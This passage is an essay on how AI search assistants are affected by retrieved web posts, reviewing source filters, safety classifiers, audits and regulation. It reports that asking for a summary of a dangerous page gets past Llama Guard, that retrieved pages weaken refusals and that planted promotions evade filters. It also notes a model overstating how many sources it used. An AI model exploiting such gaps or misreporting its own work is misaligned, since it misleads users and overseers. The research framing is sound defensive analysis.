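Even when posts are honest, people who had a bad experience have more reason to write them, so a hundred complaints about cancelling don't show how often it goes wrong. Posts are good evidence that something can happen and of what people did about it, but poor evidence of how common it is or what caused it.

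A good filter would therefore take account of the question as well as the source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simpler rule that gives each type of source a fixed weight:

score = similarity to the question × source weight

On a set of 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. Live posts usually lack the labels that identified weak sources in this set.

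Fixed weights can also give the wrong result. If a system multiplies similarity scores by 0.5 for forum posts and by 1 for official pages, a forum thread with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 and ranks below an official page with a similarity of 0.6. That order is probably right for a question about whether a peptide is safe, but wrong for a question about how to get past Comcast's phone menu.

### Screening the retrieved text

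A developer could instead keep user posts and remove only the suspicious ones. One method that takes little compute is to filter by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. Some attacks produce garbled text with high perplexity, which makes them easy to catch.

Zhang and colleagues compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 that contained a planted promotion. The planted text was more fluent, so the usual filter, which removes less fluent text, would throw out real comments and keep the promotions. Reversing the filter would help only a little. Given one snippet of each kind, the best of their three measures would identify the planted one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. A reversed filter would also penalise people who write well.

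A language model could also read every snippet and look for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would add 7% to 11% to an agent's model calls if it covered only user posts, and 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They do not report how many promotions it would catch.

Screening pages also did little to help models refuse harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues ran their saved pages through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged only 39.4% of the pages that fulfilled a harmful request, and it also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the harmful act.

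Llama Guard did much better when it saw the harmful request together with the page. It stopped 86.1% of these pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it stopped only 35.0%. It reacted mainly to the request, so someone who asked for a summary of a dangerous page would often get past it.

### Changing how the model receives a page

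Nawal and colleagues also tried changing what the model reads and when. Without any remedy, retrieval raised the average harm score by 0.86 on their five-point scale.

| Remedy | Rise in harm score that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Give the model only the passages that best match the request | 0.88 |
| Fetch the page first, then present the harmful request | 0.64 |
| Replace the page with a summary | 0.58 |

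A large part of the rise remained in every case, though small differences between the rows mean little because these were separate tests. Selecting the best-matching passages probably failed because it keeps the most relevant text, and relevance is a large part of the problem.

Separating the fetching step from the answering step lowered the score in seven of the eight models, without making them worse at trivia questions. This separation would be harder in a search assistant, which has to read the question to know what to search for. A developer could have one model search and another answer, but this experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

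### Screening the answers

Checking the finished answers worked best against harmful requests. In the main experiment, nearly half of the agents' answers had been harmful. With Llama Guard checking the answers, 5.1% were harmful, compared with 3.6% for models that used the same check without retrieval.

But the check also blocked 21% to 25% of the answers it should have let through. All of these were answers to harmful requests, so the false-positive rate for ordinary questions may be much lower.

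This result favours the view that developers are in control, because a developer can run such a check without judging any source or asking a platform for help. But the check wouldn't stop planted recommendations, since naming a restaurant isn't unsafe.

Comparing altered reports with clean ones doesn't catch those either, because the two are so similar. Zhang and colleagues did not test a more direct check, such as looking up whether each recommended business exists. That lookup would catch an invented company but not a real one that had paid for praise.

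### Instructions to the model

Yu and colleagues tested safety prompts on agents that retrieved from Wikipedia, a well-moderated source. The agents refused 80% of unsafe questions on average without the prompts and 85% with them. The same models refused 97% without retrieval, so the prompts recovered only about a third of the lost refusals. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 85% to 76% when the prompts were added, although this could be chance.

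Telling a model which sources to prefer can also have little effect. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume membership talks. The service used Google's Gemini, and its prompt listed trusted websites and told the model to prefer them. Those sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it.

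A developer can enforce a list in software instead, but the same study found that this can have drawbacks. The researchers had the service answer each of 287 questions twice, once from the open web and once from an archive of about 670 vetted articles. Five reviewers then checked many of the answers.

| Reviewers' judgement | Open web | Vetted archive |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 91.5% | 48.5% |
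| Publishable with minor edits, among those that answered the question | 72% | 87% |

The reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they checked. The archive's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they didn't cover recent events. When the archive lacked the material for an answer, the model usually responded that the material was missing. That response is better than a confident answer from a bad source, but a service that gave it half the time would soon lose its users.

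Developers can also write narrow instructions to fix a known fault. After Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme while searching for its own surname, xAI told it that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about its identity and that it should avoid searching for answers to them. xAI later added "even when asked" to the instruction to avoid searching, according to Willison (2025). Such instructions do not protect against misleading pages on other subjects.

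### Ratings of whole sites

Any filter needs a way to tell good sources from bad ones. Ratings of whole websites are the easiest to apply, because a developer can look up a site without reading the page. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used such ratings to compare the sources that chat assistants cited. Perplexity cited the highest share of highly credible sites, while Qwen Chat cited the highest share of unrated sites. A developer who filters by rating has to decide what to do with unrated sites. Excluding them would probably affect small and new sites most, including some that are reliable.

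A site rating also gives every page on a site the same grade. The Icelandic reviewers flagged pages on Vísir, a mainstream news site, eight times. Every Vísir page they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public. The problem is worse on Reddit, because a site rating can't distinguish an experienced patient from a supplement seller in the same thread.

### Votes, notes and removals

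Signals from the platform can do this because they apply to individual posts, but they are also the signals that marketers try hardest to fake. Even honest votes are limited, because they show what a community likes, whether or not it is accurate. In a study of Reddit cited by Zhang and colleagues, Corsi and colleagues found that some communities consistently upvote material from sources with low credibility.

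Community Notes on X address accuracy more directly, but only about 3% of the posts that users asked Grok to check displayed one. An assistant can therefore infer almost nothing about a post's accuracy from the absence of a note.

Removals are also an ambiguous signal, since a post may still be online because moderators judged it acceptable or because they never noticed it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade. A developer who relies on any of these signals also gives some control back to the platform.

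### Agreement among sources

A developer could require several independent sources before an assistant repeats a claim. In the Cornell tests, this rule would have stopped the promotions planted on a single page, because the invented businesses appeared nowhere else. The rule would also exclude a restaurant that opened last week, or a rare side effect that only one patient has described.

The independence of sources is hard to establish. One agency can post the same recommendation from twenty accounts, and the Pravda network republishes the same stories on about 150 sites. Honest sources can share an origin too, and five news articles based on one press release amount to one source. In Iceland, a common objection was that an answer cited a secondary report when the original was available.

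Agreement can also hide a one-sided answer. Einarsson and colleagues point out that every source in an answer can pass a quality check while the answer presents only one side of a dispute.

### The model's own judgement

The remaining option is to let the language model judge source quality. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five small open models to rate the authority of websites and compared the ratings with PageRank, which scores a site by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

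Showing the models some text from each site generally reduced the agreement. When Llama-3-8B scored a list of sites, its correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that authority is different from good writing. That distinction fits the Cornell result that planted comments are unusually fluent.

But PageRank measures prominence, not truth, so this test would count a model as wrong if it lowered a famous site's rating after detecting an error there. A smaller experiment provides better evidence. It used 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and keeping only the sources that a model rated as authoritative made its answers more accurate. However, the questions had checkable answers, and the researchers chose subjects on which weak sources often mislead. The same filter might do badly on a question about cancelling broadband,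 where the company's own website could easily be rated above its customers' posts.

### The politics of a quality filter

The main objection to quality filters is that they are also a form of moderation. Someone decides which sources count as reliable, and that decision can favour one side of a political dispute even when made in good faith.

In Iceland, the reviewers were five social science students with a background in European affairs. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might see the reviewers as favouring the EU. Only two of the news outlets the service cited have audiences that lean nationalist, and reviewers flagged both. A national survey offers some independent support for these judgements, since it also rated the heavily flagged outlets as less politically independent. But a filter built from the flags would probably have removed more material from opponents of EU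 membership than from supporters just before a vote on the subject, and it could have done so even if every flag was justified.

Grok's developer, xAI, started from nearly the opposite idea of quality. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", according to PolitiFact. He had also posted that X is "the best source of news" and that its users "are the media now", according to Columbia Journalism Review. In its published prompt for Grok 4, which Kröger and Barkett reproduce, xAI asked for sources from all sides, then added, "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased."

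Taken literally, this rule is modest because it covers only opinions, not factual reports. The Icelandic team also told its model to avoid opinion columns, but its rule included blogs and partisan sites, whereas this version of Grok's rule singled out the media and left out opinions posted on X. After the July outbreak, xAI added X users to a similar line in the bot's prompt.

A New York Times analysis, reported by The Decoder, found that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the political right as it rewrote the chatbot's instructions. On 8 July 2025, Grok's answer was that there were "potentially infinite" genders. On 11 July, xAI instructed it not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and its answer then called the same idea "subjective fluff". xAI changed other instructions too, so the rule about the media may not have caused the shift.

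The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation is a clearer case of a political filter. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company withdrew it after users found it in the public prompt. The rule rejected sources for their conclusion, regardless of their track record. A developer should at least be able to apply a quality rule before knowing which side a source takes.

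### Having no filter is also a choice

Defenders of filters reply that an unfiltered assistant isn't neutral either. If the developer doesn't judge sources, the search engine's ranking and any preferences the model learned in training determine which ones the assistant uses. On X, that could mean favouring posts with the most engagement.

The Icelandic study gives this reply some support. The service's web answers cited news outlets whose audiences leaned to the right of the population, and never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. When the researchers put the same questions to the same model a few days apart, with a nearly identical prompt, the political lean disappeared and the model cited RÚV 50 times, with or without the list of trusted sites. The known differences were the date and the format in which the model listed its citations. Users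 would have received one of these two political profiles, though nobody had chosen either.

This shows that sources can be slanted without a deliberate filter, but not that a filter would make them fairer. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of approved lists because they concentrate editorial power in whoever maintains them. They prefer to measure and disclose the quality of an assistant's sources, and suggest that independent experts could label them. They also suggest letting users choose which sites an assistant may search. That would take the decision away from both the platform and the developer, but some people would choose only sites they already agree with.

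## Whether source-quality audits belong in alignment evaluations

Einarsson and colleagues would rather measure the quality of an assistant's sources than confine the assistant to an approved list. A source-quality audit would measure this quality by checking what the assistant retrieves, how reliable the material is and how much it changes the answers. Developers already run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model or assistant behaves as its developer and the public intend. They report many of the results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

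Whether a source-quality audit counts as an alignment evaluation matters in practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company made alignment evaluations a condition for using the model internally. A poor source-quality score would probably not delay a model in the same way.

### The case for testing the whole system

Most people use models through products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, which add a system prompt, tools and filters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model alone, because harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They were writing about misuse, but the argument also applies to search, because whether a model can safely rely on a popular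 comment depends on who can post, promote and remove comments on that site.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, gives an idea of how much the rest of the system can matter. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 percentage points) without a system prompt and 94% of the time (±7) on claude.ai, where Anthropic's default prompt applies. The margins of error are too small to explain the gap. Retrieved text enters the same context as the system prompt, so a developer can't assume that it leaves safety scores unchanged. In most of the small models that Yu and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues tested, retrieved text clearly weakened refusals.

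A model can also do well on a political test while its searches are slanted. In November 2025 Anthropic tested several companies' models for political even-handedness, and Grok 4 scored 96%, according to Fortune (2025). Four months earlier, users had noticed Grok 4 searching X for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and abortion. xAI changed Grok's instructions in between, so the two findings are compatible. But Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats opposing requests with similar care, and a model could do that while taking its opinions from its owner.

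Developers already treat outside text as a safety matter when it contains instructions. In OpenAI's prompt injection tests, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The invented restaurant tip in the Cornell experiments contained no instructions, so a model could get a perfect score on these tests and still recommend the restaurant. It seems arbitrary to count obeying injected instructions as a safety problem but leave repeating an invented tip to the search team.

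### Live sources change from run to run

One objection is that a test score based on live search goes out of date almost at once. Researchers often measure how much two lists of sources overlap by dividing the number of sources on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten with five sources in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Three sets of results use this measure:

- In *Don't Measure Once* (2026), the sources that AI search engines cited on consecutive days overlapped by 0.34 to 0.42 on average, between January and March 2026.
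- In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), the websites cited in repeated runs of the same query overlapped by about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.
- In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), the pages cited in ten runs of one query had a median overlap of just over 0.01. The names of people, groups and other entities in the reports overlapped by about 0.12.

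If two source lists are equally long, an overlap score of 0.35 means that about half of each list carries over, so *Don't Measure Once* overstates the change when it equates that score with roughly 65% of sources changing overnight. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on how sources get into AI answers, reports that runs within 24 hours overlapped about as little as runs on different days. Most of the day-to-day difference is therefore ordinary variation between runs, which an auditor can average out by asking each question several times.

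Slower changes are harder to deal with. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined which pages of a website the assistants cited more than others on the same site, over 90 days. Within any two-week window, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Two weeks later, the share still in common was 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks it was 14%, 29% and 0%. An audit from March is therefore a poor guide to which pages an assistant will cite in June.

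However, an audit can work even if the assistant retrieves different pages each time, as long as the rate of bad answers is fairly stable. That rate could hold steady while the pages change, much as two opinion polls can produce similar results without sharing any respondents. It won't always do so. In Iceland, the political lean of an assistant's news sources disappeared within days. Developers would have to repeat an audit regularly, which makes it more like monitoring than a one-time test before release.

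### Whose fault a bad answer is

Another objection is that live tests don't separate the model's faults from faults in the web content it retrieves. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which caused a rise in bad answers.

Testing the old and new models on the same saved pages makes it much easier to tell changes in the models from changes in the search results. But saved pages age, and new kinds of manipulation won't appear in them. A developer could also tune a model, even unintentionally, to do well on pages used in many earlier tests. An audit would therefore need both saved pages, to help find the cause of a change, and live search, to measure what users currently receive.

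### Accuracy, product design or alignment

The hardest objection to answer is that source quality has little to do with alignment. If Grok gives the wrong number of car deliveries because it read an inaccurate post, it has made an error that doesn't involve anyone's values. Whether an assistant should favour customers' stories or official pages is a design choice, and reasonable companies can differ on it. If developers called every such error misalignment, the word would stop being useful, and the extra tests would compete for staff with tests for sabotage or help with weapons.

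Anthropic's system card partly follows this division. Its capabilities chapter includes "agentic search", which tests how well the model finds answers. But the card's alignment assessment has a section on factual hallucinations, which are false claims a model makes without support. So Anthropic already treats some questions of accuracy as part of alignment, at least where they bear on honesty.

A developer could sort the audit's results by what changes in the assistant's answers when the sources change. Results where only facts or recommendations change belong with accuracy tests, while those where the assistant's values change belong in an alignment evaluation. The same audit can produce both if the graders score them separately. This answers most of the objection, although some cases fall in between. An assistant that repeatedly recommends an untested peptide because vendors praised it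 has made a factual mistake and also treated vendors as authorities on safety.

Developers might also optimize for the audit score. The easiest way to raise the share of reputable sources is to drop user posts altogether, but that would hurt people who rely on those posts to learn, for example, how to get past Comcast's phone menu. A source-quality audit should therefore also measure whether the answers are useful.

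### What current audits measure

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, by Vykopal and colleagues, is one of the more thorough audits. The researchers took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 on each of five topics, including health and the war in Ukraine. They asked the assistants about each claim in six ways, three times posing as someone checking the claim and three times as someone who believed it. They looked up the cited websites in a database of credibility ratings, then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the statements in the answers.

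| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Statements the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

A low rate of bad sources can still affect many conversations if an assistant cites many sources. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about six, which partly explains why GPT-5 cited a disinformation site four times as often. The number of bad sources doesn't show how much an assistant relies on them. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible site, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sites.

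GPT-5 switched on its own to a slower "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others. Reasoning may help a model choose sources, but the questions that triggered the mode may also have had better sources available.

This audit has an important gap for assistants that read live posts, because Vykopal and colleagues put all social media in a single category, "mixed", whatever the quality of the individual post. They left out websites without a rating and classed government websites as credible. Under that rule, Claude's use of Russia's election commission as a source on Latvian elections could count as credible. They asked all the questions in English and ran the tests in the second half of 2025.

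Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, instead measured the share of cited pages that an AI had written. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected 26,266 different pages from the citations. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which labelled about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

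The true share may be higher than 16%. Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, but it failed to flag 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If all 105 articles were AI-generated and Pangram misses the same proportion elsewhere, the true share would be about 23% (16 / 0.69). Including the 27% of pages that the researchers couldn't extract could raise or lower the figure.

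It is also unclear how much harm these pages do. An AI-written page can be accurate, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge, and a propaganda site can employ human writers. They also found that 97.1% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. This may be more useful to a developer, because a list that rates only the most-cited sites would miss nearly all of these pages.

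NPR and NewsGuard graded whether chatbots' answers debunked false claims, which is closer to what users care about than a count of websites. But they didn't control what the chatbots retrieved, so their results can't show whether failures came from how the models handled their sources or from bad search results.

None of these audits removes a source to see whether the answer changes, so they can't measure the conditional effect. Citation counts are a poor substitute, as Co-STORM's results showed. Martinez argues that measuring a source's real contribution ideally means running the same question with and without that source.

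Audits can also overstate exposure by making an assistant search. Vykopal and colleagues turned search on for every question, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did so for ChatGPT. In one study that Martinez reviews, 57.8% of ChatGPT's runs involved no search at all. Exposure therefore has two parts:

exposure = chance that the assistant searches × chance that a search brings the page to the model

If a page reaches the model in half of all searches but the assistant searches in only 42.2% of runs, the model is exposed to the page in about 21% of runs. An auditor who discards the runs without a search would report 50%.

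### What developers test before release

Anthropic's account of its tests for political even-handedness and election integrity doesn't mention live search. The even-handedness test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for opposite political views, and a Claude model grades the answers. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The election integrity test has 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. Anthropic ran both tests with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai.

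This gap is notable because Anthropic relies on search for elections. Its update on election safeguards presents web search as a way for Claude to give current information about candidates and results, which its training data may lack. Anthropic tested whether Claude searches when asked about candidates in the 2026 midterms, and Claude did 92% to 95% of the time. The test covers the first part of exposure, but not which pages Claude then read or whether they changed how evenly it treated the candidates.

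The same card also reports how well the model resists prompt injection, including when it uses a web browser. Its successor's card appears to keep this structure, judging by the section headings in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model without its product safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. It has dropped two older injection tests, including one on search and function calls, because recent models nearly always pass them. Its newer tests in realistic browsing settings check for harmful actions, such as making unauthorised purchases or losing data.

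OpenAI tests the model without safeguards because the test is stricter when the model has to refuse without help. The same reason supports including retrieval, since relevant pages sometimes weaken refusals and leaving them out can make the test easier. The experiments found much smaller effects in larger models, and current models may hardly be affected, but a developer could check with little extra work by rerunning its existing refusal tests with saved pages attached.

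xAI says it tests the whole Grok bot, which is the right thing to test. However, those tests missed the old instructions in July 2025.

### An audit built from published methods

An auditor could combine methods that researchers have already used:

1. Choose a fixed set of questions and ask each in three to five wordings. Repeat each wording several times. Martinez suggests seven or eight repeats as a starting point, which an auditor should adjust once a pilot has shown how much the answers vary.
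2. Log whether the assistant searched, the queries it wrote, the results it received and the text that reached the model, along with the date, location and model version.
3. Check a month later which of the logged posts the platform has removed.
4. Save the retrieved pages as a frozen corpus. Run the questions again with the removed posts included, and once more with the next search results in their place.
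5. Run the same questions without retrieval, and with harmless text on the same subject.
6. Repeat the audit every few months with the same version of the model.

The graders shouldn't know which condition an answer came from, and they should score facts, recommendations and values separately. The table gives invented results for one such audit.

| What the assistant reads | Bad answers | Increase over the row above |
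|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | – |
| Harmless text on the subject | 3% | 1 point, from having relevant text at all |
| Saved pages without the removed posts | 4% | 1 point, from the posts and pages the platform left up |
| Saved pages with the removed posts | 8% | 4 points, from the posts the platform later removed |

In this example, faster moderation could have prevented half of the bad answers. If most of the increase had come in the second row, moderation would have made little difference, and the developer would need to change how the model handles retrieved text. If the rate in the first row were high, the likely cause would be the model or its instructions.

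The comparison in the last row misses some of the moderators' influence. If a platform removes a post within minutes, the assistant never retrieves it, and the post never enters the log. The audit therefore measures only the harm caused by slow moderation. The auditor would also have to separate posts the platform removed from posts their authors deleted.

Logging is the hardest step for outsiders. According to one tester's notes, *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, OpenAI's Responses API returns the exact search query and a list of sources. The model often overstated how many sources it had used when the tester asked, so an auditor should rely on the API's records instead. Those records may also be incomplete. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that the data fields that appear to list every retrieved page contain only the pages the assistant cites, so outsiders can study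 citations but can't tell which pages the assistant read and left out.

Replacing the pages is harder still. The Cornell team could do it because it ran open-source agents. An outsider could build a similar agent around a commercial model, but that would test the model with a different search tool rather than test ChatGPT or Grok as people use them. Only the developer or someone with access to its systems can carry out the fourth step on the finished product.

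### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise in bad answers from 4% to 8%, as in the last two rows of the table. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With separate, independent questions in each condition, the number needed per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

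Here p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.08, so the formula gives 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 questions per condition. NPR's 30 questions are far too few to detect a change of this size in any one chatbot.

Repeating a question provides less information than asking a new one. Martinez warns that answers cluster by question, source and date, and that treating every run as independent understates the uncertainty. If the auditor asks each question eight times, and the correlation between bad results in two runs of the same question is 0.5, each condition needs 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 times as many answers as it would if the runs were independent. That is about 2,475 answers, from only about 310 different questions.

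An audit can use fewer questions if it asks the assistant the same ones with and without the removed posts and compares the answers in pairs. A frozen corpus makes this possible. If including the removed posts turns a good answer bad for 5% of questions and a bad one good for 1%, about 290 questions, each run once per condition, are enough to detect the difference.

The auditor can also concentrate on questions for which the assistant retrieved a removed post. If this happens for one question in five, an overall rise of 4 percentage points means a rise of 20 points among those questions, from 4% to 24% assuming they start at the average rate. Detecting that takes only about 45 such questions per condition, although the auditor has to run many more to find that many.

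These numbers are small for a developer that already runs 1,350 pairs of political prompts. Grading the answers would probably take the most work, especially for questions about values, where people may disagree about which answers are bad.

### Who could require an audit

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer explain that these platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights (Articles 34 and 35). The Act names recommender systems, which choose what users see, as a factor in those risks. Regulators can demand an explanation of how such a system works, and approved researchers can request non-public data to study the risks (Article 40).

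The last power could help with the third step of the audit, because a researcher studying X could ask for records of which posts it removed or restricted, and when. Those records would also cover posts that X removed before Grok could retrieve them, which a log of Grok's searches would not include.

The Act fits Grok fairly well because Grok is built into X. Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission has opened a formal investigation into risks from Grok's deployment in the EU. The investigation could cover the posts Grok reads but, as they describe it, doesn't have to. The Act fits less well when one company's assistant reads another company's platform. Reddit's moderation and ChatGPT's search can affect the same answer, and requiring either company to assess its own service could leave out the combined effect.

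The EU's AI Act covers the companies that develop the models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is uncertain how far these powers extend to search, because they centre on the model and search is part of the product built around it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act focuses on severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Propaganda in election answers might count as manipulation, but a planted restaurant tip almost certainly wouldn't.

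A legal duty would also have to specify the audit method. Bekavac and Mayer cite other researchers' warning that without concrete methods, audits of platforms can turn into "audit-washing", which makes a company look accountable without testing much. If a rule required only the share of credible sources, a company could easily comply with an audit of this kind.

### Who could run one

Outside evaluators now work within two of the main developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

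These evaluators are better placed than outsiders to rerun a question with different retrieved pages, because that requires access to the product's internal systems. Their published work has mostly concerned other dangers. In Anthropic's September system card, for example, METR's findings helped the company judge how much the model could speed up AI research. A source-quality audit would have to fall within the scope of the OpenAI agreements, and METR would have to choose it over risks it probably considers more serious.

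Evaluators at OpenAI would also have no special access to Reddit's moderation records. They could check later whether a post was still up, but they might not learn why it had disappeared. SpaceXSI owns both Grok and X, so it has the data from both the assistant and the platform. It could run the whole audit without asking another company for data, and it could also keep the results private.
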